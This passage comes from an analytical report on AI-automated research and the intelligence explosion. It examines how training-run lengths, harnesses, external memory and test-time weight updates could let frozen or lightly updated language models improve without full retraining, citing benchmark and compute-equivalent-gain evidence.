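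An even split probably overstates training's share of computing power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, drew on the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of the computing power companies devote to research and development goes into experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If training took a quarter of the total, the loss of research computing power would stretch 5 months to less than 7. However, each run would take longer, which would reduce the saving.

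New designs bring another problem that neither spreadsheet includes, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls a "paradigm tax". Models learn to work with transformers from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people have written about them. If AI systems invent a replacement, there will be no such collection for it. They need many examples to learn a subject, so they may be worse at improving the new design than the old one. They could write their own teaching material, but this would take time and computing power. The article gives this problem and the growing difficulty of improving training data as reasons for a slower start, but predicts that they would less than double the length of the intelligence explosion. Its argument has the same form as Davidson's. If every step takes longer by the same proportion, each step is still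 shorter than the one before.

### Whether training runs can keep getting shorter

Davidson's first method requires training time to keep halving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if it cannot. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If each generation takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, so capability stays finite however much each one improves on the last. Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if generation times fall rapidly towards zero. Ord expects growth to stop accelerating when developers cannot shorten the generation time any further.

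Growth could still be very fast before then. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, any fixed delay rules out an infinite result. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by r once per delay. With the value of r they use for illustration, 1.386, the total number of software doublings would double about every six months if the delay were three months, and about every two months if it were one month. A minimum training time therefore changes the mathematical form of the explosion more than its practical importance, at least until software approaches its physical limits.

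Davidson and Houlden include such limits in their later model. Software can improve only up to a ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its starting point, and r falls steadily as software approaches that ceiling. They simulated thousands of possible futures with and without the rule that adds one doubling for retraining, and the rule made a negligible difference. The probability of packing at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For at least ten years of progress, the figures were 19% and 17%.

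Retraining appears to make rapid progress slightly more likely, which is odd. Random variation between simulations could explain this, but so could the rule itself, because Davidson and Houlden apply it in both directions. When progress slows, developers can use longer training runs, which makes the slowdown gentler. The small effect also follows from their central value of r, since moving from N = 20 to N = 21 hardly matters. Most importantly, they assume that their estimate of the initial speed already accounts for training time. The variant therefore does not test an abrupt start with long training runs, the case that caused the large delay in Davidson's simulation.

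### How long frontier training runs last

Davidson's figure of 100 days matches published training times. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020. Grok 3 used about nine times as much computation as Llama 3.1 in almost the same time, so the increase in computation came from more and better chips. The list ends in July 2025.

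Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical maximum of roughly nine months around 2027. On that trend, a leading run in late 2026 would take about seven months. The disclosed runs from 2023 to early 2025 show no such growth, so seven months may be too high. If it is right, and if automated research arrived without warning, extrapolating from Davidson's two results suggests that the N = 3 case would take roughly 20 to 26 months, depending on the method, rather than 16.

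A long training run ties a developer to the methods it had at the start, while a rival that starts later can use better ones, so developers would probably shorten their runs as progress speeds up. If methods improve at a constant rate g, a run of length L that ends on a given date provides effective training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper hardware, which together give a best length of 8.6 months. In Davidson's N = 3 case, software initially doubles in 35 days and hardware does not improve, so the best length starts at about 50 days and falls as progress accelerates.

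Developers would therefore have a strong reason to abandon seven-month runs once research sped up. If they did this before automation was complete, the N = 3 result would fall between Davidson's 10 and 16 months. The delay would be even shorter if a design needed as little computation as Byrnes expects, with full runs taking a couple of weeks.

### Improvements that need no new training run

Davidson's main results leave out add-ons, although he says that add-ons could allow a very fast explosion without any retraining from scratch. His spreadsheet without retraining gives a rough idea of how that might go. He thinks it suits better prompts, better use of tools, cheaper ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning, all of which take effect on an existing model almost immediately. On this reading, the N = 3 result is 5 months if add-ons supply all the progress and 16 months if they supply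 none.

The 5-month figure assumes that add-ons never run out. Davidson and Houlden suspect that they would, because improvements to an unchanged base model may bring steeply diminishing returns. A developer would more plausibly use both methods, improving the current model with add-ons while its successor trains. At the initial pace of the N = 3 case, software would double almost three times during a 100-day run. Add-ons would therefore have to make the current model's software about seven times better to prevent any slowdown, and do so again during the next run. Estimates of compute-equivalent gains, which express an add-on's benefit as extra training computation, give some indication of whether improvements that large are realistic.

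## Measured gains from additions that leave a model's weights unchanged

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that most of the methods they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. On those figures, a sevenfold improvement within one training run looks possible. However, most of the methods involved some fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Tests of software added around frozen models have since given mixed results, from no detectable gain to a rise of more than 35 percentage points on one benchmark. The gains have been largest where models had been losing information that they could use.

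### How software gives a frozen model a memory

An external memory works by selecting text and putting it into a frozen model's context window. The most common method is retrieval, which has four steps:

1. Software cuts documents or old conversations into pieces, often about a paragraph long.
2. A small neural network called an embedding model turns each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Pieces with similar meanings get similar vectors.
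3. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector as well and looks for the closest stored vectors.
4. The software copies the matching pieces into the context window, where the model reads them along with the request.

A common measure of closeness between a request q and a piece d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

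Similarity is only a rough guide to relevance, as tasks in *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) show. In one, a model must search a large collection of documents for people who meet several conditions, such as enjoying fruit. A vector search can find a passage about someone's fondness for watermelon, which a search for the word "fruit" would miss, but it may also return a passage about a watermelon-scented candle. In another task, one memo names the teacher of a course, a second gives her a Monday lesson, and a third places the course's teacher on Friday. No memo looks wrong alone, so checking for suspicious claims one at a time can miss the contradiction.

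Models can also write their own notes. While playing unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned to make. Notes take up little space, but anything the model does not record is lost.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, compaction has a model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. The simplest alternative is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more careful version of compaction for programming. It moves bulky outputs into files, leaves a short preview of each, trims old messages, and asks a model for a summary only if the text is still too long. On a benchmark in which models write whole programs, this cut the text that two models read by 54% and 77%, but lowered their scores by 4.9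 and 3.9 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the removal of details that the models needed again later.

Tools let a model hand work to ordinary programs such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters. A model that can run code can also store procedures as programs. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle games, gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a route-finding program for a maze game and later added programs for combat and predicting the guards' patrols.

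Finally, a harness can have a model try several times and keep one answer. It can choose the most common answer, run tests on each answer, or use another model to judge them. Each extra attempt takes more compute. Repeated attempts help only if at least one is right and the selection method can identify it.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a harness's procedure but unable to represent the whole procedure by itself. This offers one reason why such simple software can help a capable model. It also supports the reply to Byrnes that a chain of passes through a network can achieve what a single pass cannot.

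### What a model must already know to use a memory

Retrieval supplies text, but the model must still identify the relevant parts and use them. Davidson and colleagues describe early signs that the benefit of such additions depends on the model's own ability. Small versions of GPT-3 gained little from solved examples in the context window, while larger ones could learn a task from them. Small versions of Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator and a search engine, had difficulty learning to use the tools at all.

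Recent models have the same problem. Kimi-K2.6 averaged at most 1.5% across Pham and colleagues' four tasks with every harness they tested. In the failures they analyzed, some harnesses did not reuse evidence already found, did not check candidates, or ran out of budget before answering.

A memory built into a network's layers needs training because the network has to learn to read a new kind of input. A memory that supplies ordinary text avoids this, since every language model can already read text. But Byrnes's objection about unchanged weights applies to every method described so far. The benchmarks below mostly measure whether a model completes a task, so they can't show whether a memory could support the open-ended growth of new concepts.

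### Translating a gain into training compute

A few points on a mathematics test and a few points on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its score with the add-on, and estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C.

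In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few problems solved step by step, and the model imitates the format. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this improved Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The gain is therefore equivalent to using roughly 9 times the training compute (540/62).

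The add-on needs no training, but it makes the model write up to ten times as much. The compute used per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so ten times the text from the 62-billion-weight model takes about as much compute as a short answer from the 540-billion-weight model. Here the add-on saves training compute but doesn't reduce the compute needed for a good answer. In Davidson's growth model, a ninefold gain of this kind would therefore count for much less than a ninefold improvement in software.

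The survey's other estimates show a similar trade-off:

| Method | Are the model's weights changed? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
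| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | No | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 candidate answers | No, but a fine-tuned copy does the rating | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | Yes | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Yes | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
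| Retrieval built into the network | Yes | Over 43 on one dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |

Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, puts the usual gain at 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training cost. It later gives a range of 5 to 30 times, with one-time costs always under 10% of the training cost and often under 0.1%. These costs include fine-tuning but exclude running costs and human labour. Only three of the quantified gains in the survey's main table come from methods without fine-tuning, and all three make the model several times more expensive to run, while most of the fine-tuned methods add little or nothing to running costs. The headline figure is therefore better evidence for low-cost post-training than for software around a frozen model.

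Several of the individual estimates are probably too high. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, so a better-trained one would have been harder to match. The survey also found smaller gains from chain of thought when it used data from newer models. A large estimate can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve scores on a particular test. For example, one extrapolation implied that fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking a majority vote improved results on a mathematics benchmark as much as 1.2 million times more training compute would. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these extrapolated values implausible and note that researchers may choose benchmarks on which their methods do well.

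One also cannot multiply the gains together. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several methods serve the same task, but they had too little data to measure them. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly such gains grow over time, but concluded that this would require experiments, particularly on how well different methods combine, because the existing data were insufficient. Models also now get some of these gains from training. Developers train them to reason step by step, so a prompt that asks for this probably adds much less than it did to PaLM.

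### Comparing a developer's training with better software

In March 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 agents gained from post-training and from changes to the harness around the model, using 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, server repair and questions that required web research. With METR's simplest harness, which only let the model run commands and Python code, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 25 percentage points, which was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

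METR then tried to improve the agent built around the June 2023 release. It added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a fine-tuned copy of it, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness.

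The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model, which may explain part of the 5%. It also lacked full access to GPT-4's weights and did not try several obvious techniques. Still, the result suggests that a harness adds much less once a developer has trained a model to act as an agent.

METR's newer *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reached a similar result when it tested whether commercial coding harnesses let models complete longer tasks. It compared Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, with a basic loop in which Claude Opus 4.5 takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, which is what one would expect from two equally good harnesses. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own harness for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of resamples.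 Quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

The commercial products may be better suited to their normal use, in which a person checks the work. In METR's unattended tests, GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering more help, although no user was present. METR could not detect an advantage from these harnesses, even though the companies had put a great deal of work into them and optimised them for their own models.

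### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of non-public games. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

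The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

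The headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra's Standard score was 62.7% and its Provider Adapter score was 98.6%, a gap of 36 points. With reasoning effort set to none, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. The Standard score was even lower at low effort, 17.5%, which suggests that individual results are noisy or that a little hidden reasoning doesn't help if the harness discards it. The Provider Adapter scores hardly varied with effort.

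OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why preserving context matters. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model had to interpret the game again each time from its recent moves and brief notes, without the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text.

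OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's test of Astra supports the explanation. The result is also consistent with the losses from compaction that Hu and colleagues measured, because the baselines were different. On ARC-AGI-3, compaction replaced a method that deleted old messages, while the programming tests compared it with a harness that did not compress the history.

The two Astra scores show that changing only the software around a frozen model can raise its result on a difficult benchmark from partial success to near perfection. They are weaker evidence that an add-on can supply a missing ability. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to rely on. ARC Prize does this deliberately, because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and believes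 a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

The benchmark score rose by 37 points because the test setup became more like OpenAI's products. OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and Codex before ARC Prize tested Astra, so users did not see a similar jump.

The new model also contributed more than the harness did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol still scored about 60 points below Astra, although that comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra the non-public ones.

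Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a vendor's harness raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from its leaderboard score of 30.16% to 99.95%, which would weaken the preceding point if it held up. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure, and a developer who can study the public games can also adjust a harness to suit them.

Astra's result cannot be converted into a compute-equivalent gain because no model has reached 99.9% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize stresses that the games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is a general AI. The scores measure how well Astra learned each game while playing it, not whether it kept new skills afterward.

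### Buying a higher score with more attempts

Johan Land, an independent researcher, obtained a large gain by a different method, selecting answers from many attempts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his system for an earlier ARC benchmark, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In February 2026 the system had the highest verified score, 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

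The system uses existing models to generate up to 29 candidate answers. The models treat the puzzle as text in some attempts and as an image in others, and in others they write code to solve it. If the early attempts agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three judge models read all the reasoning together, and each picks a first and a second choice. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one. The system submits the two grids with the highest scores because the benchmark allows two answers.

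Land reasoned that on puzzles too hard for the leading models, the most common answer will usually be wrong. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more cases than a majority vote and accounted for 13% of the system's total cost. He also tried detailed prompt templates and repeatedly revising answers, but both made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score.

This shows how quickly one person can add something to finished models. Land developed the design over several months on earlier models and assembled the final version in December 2025 with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. But the system cost $38.99 per puzzle, and an upgraded model overtook its score within days. Better judging also cannot help when every candidate answer is wrong, as all 29 were on one puzzle that Land discusses.

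### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Hu and colleagues tested whether stronger models benefit less from elaborate software. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a minimal harness and in OpenCode, a full commercial-style product. On SWE-bench Pro, where models repair faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points (18 of 300 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 (8 tasks) with the strongest. These differences are small, so the trend is suggestive at best. On an older version of the benchmark, the advantage of OpenHands, another elaborate harness, also fell, from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

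Among DeepSeek's models, by contrast, OpenCode did little for the weakest, helped those in the middle, and added only 0.6 points to the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a complicated harness, and that a much better model no longer needs one.

On larger and less familiar tasks, the relationship was reversed. When models had to write a whole program that behaved like an existing one, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. It added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers also built their own small harness to find out which parts mattered. Better file tools and specialised helper agents produced most of the gain, while general-purpose helpers lowered the scores.

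Records of individual runs show what the new harness changed. Without it, Qwen3.7-Max ran 133 small experiments on the data-processing program jq before writing its own copy, which passed only 25% of the tests. With the harness, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. On another program, the harness increased the number of experiments the model ran before writing from three to 45. In both cases the model could already do the work, and the harness improved how it divided its effort.

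Hu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the gain differs between tasks. Developers have concentrated on fault repair for years and have probably trained models for it directly, so a harness that supplies good habits adds little. If this is correct, the gain on a given kind of task shrinks as developers train the habits into the weights, and new gains appear on tasks that models have only just become able to do.

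Pham and colleagues found that, on long documents, weaker models gained more from a harness. With the best of four harnesses for each model, average scores rose from 0% to 38.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 60% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that starts at 60% has less room to improve. Some scores fell sharply despite the higher averages. On the task with contradictory memos, OpenCode lowered Sol's score from 44% to 10%, while the minimal harness raised it to 100%.

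In some cases, good software nearly removes the performance gap between large and small models. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) describes a method that turns recurring steps into reusable code, and reports average success rates between 44.7% and 45.3% for three models of different sizes on a web-browsing benchmark. With ordinary tool use, the rate fell from 30% for a large model to 6.7% for a small one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatically built harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores above those of the full GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks. This is the same kind of comparison as a compute-equivalent gain, but the larger model had no harness, so the result doesn't show that the smaller one would win if both had good software.

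Other work gives reasons to discount such gains. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses that greatly improved a 14-billion-weight model, but the model had initially scored worse than a program that always gives the same answer. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on small models and found that the choice of harness mattered at every size. With only four sizes, it could not determine whether the effect grew or shrank as models got larger.

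A harness, the software around a model, may improve one model but not another, which matters when the aim is to upgrade many models at once. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each model in more than one harness. After they adjusted for cost and benchmark difficulty, differences between harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, which they equate with roughly two years of falling prices. Yet on GAIA, a test of general assistants, the same change made some models better and others worse. Improvements to a model's internal design, they note, tend to help every model that adopts them. Many of the best harnesses were also built for a single benchmark and might do less well on other tasks.

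Gundlach and colleagues have no data on how harnesses improved over time. They think developers may converge on the best existing designs and then gain little more, though they expect harnesses to remain important. In Davidson's calculation, keeping progress at full speed requires a sevenfold improvement in every training cycle, so a single large saving would not be enough.

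## Experiments with models that update their weights during use

A note in a file can remind a model of something, but changing how the model interprets the note requires changing its weights. Researchers have done this with methods ranging from add-ons to full retraining. Test-time training and self-distillation work on ordinary trained models. Sparse memory fine-tuning and the updating blocks of Google's Hope need new layers, which researchers have both pretrained with the rest of a network and added to already trained ones. Titans and end-to-end test-time training require a special kind of pretraining. The better methods can add a skill or a batch of facts with little forgetting. Attempts to combine what separate copies of a model have learned have had mixed results, which matters for Patel's argument about pooled experience.

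### The update step and the low-rank adapter

Training measures a model's error with a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A model that learns during use takes the same step after its release, on the material it is working with.

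Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while a LoRA adapter trains far fewer. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. The adapter leaves W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = (W + BA)x.

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 0.8% of the number in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. A developer can also add BA to W permanently, which leaves the model no larger or slower than the original. *FURINA* (2025) describes a way to do this with several adapters at once.

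An adapter this small can store only a limited amount of information. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of different ranks on lists of invented names and phone numbers. At every rank, recall fell once the list grew past a certain length. Higher-rank adapters stored more in total but less per weight. A model that learned for years through one adapter would therefore run out of capacity unless someone enlarged the adapter or moved its contents elsewhere.

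### Training on a single puzzle

In 2024, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used adapters to solve puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, which has the same coloured-grid format as the one Land worked on. Their system trained a new adapter for every puzzle:

1. It hid one of the puzzle's solved examples and treated it as a question, with the other examples as guidance. It repeated this for each example.
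2. It flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids to produce more practice problems, up to 250 per puzzle.
3. It trained the adapter on these problems.
4. It answered the real question on several transformed copies of the puzzle and took a vote.

An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 18.3% on the public puzzles without this procedure and 47.1% with it. The gain includes the effect of voting. The procedure reached 53.0% when applied to another team's model.

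The adapter relied on more than the few examples. The researchers had already fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles, and the transformed copies supplied the knowledge that rotating a grid or swapping its colours leaves the underlying rule intact. In a smaller test, removing these copies cut accuracy by more than half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks for which no such transformations exist, test-time training raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, a gain of 7 points compared with 29 on the puzzles. The score for evaluating logical expressions fell by 5 points, perhaps because that task depends more on working through steps than on recognising a pattern.

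In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's contest, the organisers expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike their pretraining data. Reasoning models, whose weights stay fixed during use, soon did better than test-time training on ARC puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison lists one such model, OpenAI's o3, at 82.8%.

This kind of test-time training can be added to a capable model without changing how it is pretrained. But it trains a new adapter for each puzzle, starting from the same base model each time, so the model becomes more accurate on the current puzzle without accumulating experience across puzzles.

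### Moving a skill from the context window into the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can make lasting changes, but it trains a model to reproduce text that someone else wrote, which may differ greatly from what the model would write itself. Training on such text can require large corrections, which tend to damage unrelated abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids much of this damage by having a model learn from itself. The method comes close to providing the path from context to weights that is missing according to the overhang argument.

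The method uses two versions of one model. The "student" sees only a question. The "teacher" sees the question together with an expert's worked answer. The student writes its own answer, and at each token training compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the possible next tokens. It then shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's probabilities. In its basic form, the method minimises the average, over answers y that the student writes, of

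log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c),

where x is the question, c is the worked answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to y. (A variant that measures the same gap from the teacher's side worked better in practice.) The teacher's own weights follow slowly behind the student's. When the researchers kept the teacher fixed, the student learned less, and when they updated both together, training became unstable.

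On one set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% on its own and 100% when it was shown a worked answer. With the worked answer, its replies also stayed closer to its usual style than a conventionally fine-tuned model's output did. This is probably why the method causes so little forgetting, as the results for three skills illustrate. Before training, the model averaged 65.5 on six benchmarks of older abilities.

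| New skill | Score before training | Score after ordinary fine-tuning | Score after self-distillation | Older abilities after ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The averages hide some losses. After the chemistry training, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8. Still, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to lose each skill as soon as training moved to the next.

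The researchers also used self-distillation to teach the model about natural disasters from 2025 that were missing from its pretraining data. The model then answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen model with perfect retrieval, which always had the right article in its context window, scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation reached 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. The model had apparently learned to use the new facts rather than just memorizing a set of answers.

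Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. If that trend continues, leading models would benefit most, which favours adding capabilities to existing models over retraining from scratch. However, this is weak evidence, because it comes from only three model sizes on one task.

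A more basic limit is that the teacher is the same model given an example, so it can pass on only what it can already do with that example. In these experiments the examples came from outside the model, such as the chemistry demonstrations, which GPT-4o wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy material, such as conversations with users, to future work. They also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that the original method makes the student copy the teacher completely, and proposes a way to control how far the student moves.

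Repeated self-distillation would address one part of Byrnes's textbook argument, because a model could absorb the first chapter into its weights before reading the second, instead of reading every chapter with the same weights. But the experiments covered chemistry questions, tool use and medicine, which do not build on each other, so they do not show whether the method can support a long chain of new concepts.

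### Changing only the memory slots that a new fact uses

In an ordinary network, the same weights contribute to many abilities, so an update for one fact can disturb many others. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced this interference with a memory layer. They replaced one of a model's 22 feedforward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps, with a table of a million trainable slots. Each token uses only the slots that match it best, 32 in each of four parallel lookups.

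Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge, and changing them would do wide damage. The method therefore ranks slots by how specific they are to the new material:

score(i) = [c(i) / total lookups] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is the number of times the new material uses slot i, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use the slot. Lin and colleagues set N at 1,000. A slot that every general batch uses scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. A slot scores high if the new material uses it often and general text never does. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment.

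That experiment taught models with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one at a time, then tested them on a separate set of questions. Full fine-tuning cut their score on those questions by 89%, a LoRA adapter cut it by 71%, and sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by 11%. The model with the memory layer also learned at least as many of the new facts. It used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but its advantage was smaller but still present when every method used the same one. The adapter caused a large drop even though it trained only a small share of the weights. Those weights affected every token, whereas a memory slot affects only the tokens that look it up.

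Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory layer already in place, so their experiment counts as full retraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later applied the idea to a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing feedforward layers with memory layers and adding a "healing" stage of training to restore the model's general ability. The converted model learned new trivia, and its scores on other tests stayed steadier than those of a conventionally fine-tuned model. This conversion came about six months after the original experiment, although the converted model was tiny by current standards.

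Both experiments concern facts, which retrieval already handles well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the real goal as coding skills that improve with experience.

### A memory that trains itself while it reads

*Titans* (2025) describes a network in which learning during use is part of the design. Its long-term memory is a small neural network, M, and whatever it remembers is stored in M's weights. For each piece of input, the model computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to file under that label. The memory should return the value v when it receives the key k, so its error is |M(k) − v|². A large gradient means that the memory did not expect the input, and the design treats such surprising inputs as more worth remembering. In simplified form, the update has two parts:

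S_new = m × S_old − s × ∇|M(k) − v|²

M_new = (1 − f) × M_old + S_new.

S is a running record of recent surprise, so that the memory also stores what follows an unexpected event. The number m sets how long that record lasts, s is the step size, and f is the fraction of old memory that fades. To recall something, the model runs M on a new key without updating M.

All three numbers vary with the input in a way the model learns during ordinary training. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes this training as an outer round of learning that prepares the model for the inner round, which takes place during use. The outer round also trains the layers that produce keys and values and the attention mechanism that reads the memory's output, so a developer could not simply attach the module to an arbitrary trained transformer.

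According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a fine-tuned Titans model kept more than 90% accuracy on questions whose supporting facts were scattered through a million tokens of text. That is impressive memory for one long input, but it resembles a larger context window more than a skill acquired over months of work. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original results were hard to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

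### Hope from scratch and Hope inside Llama

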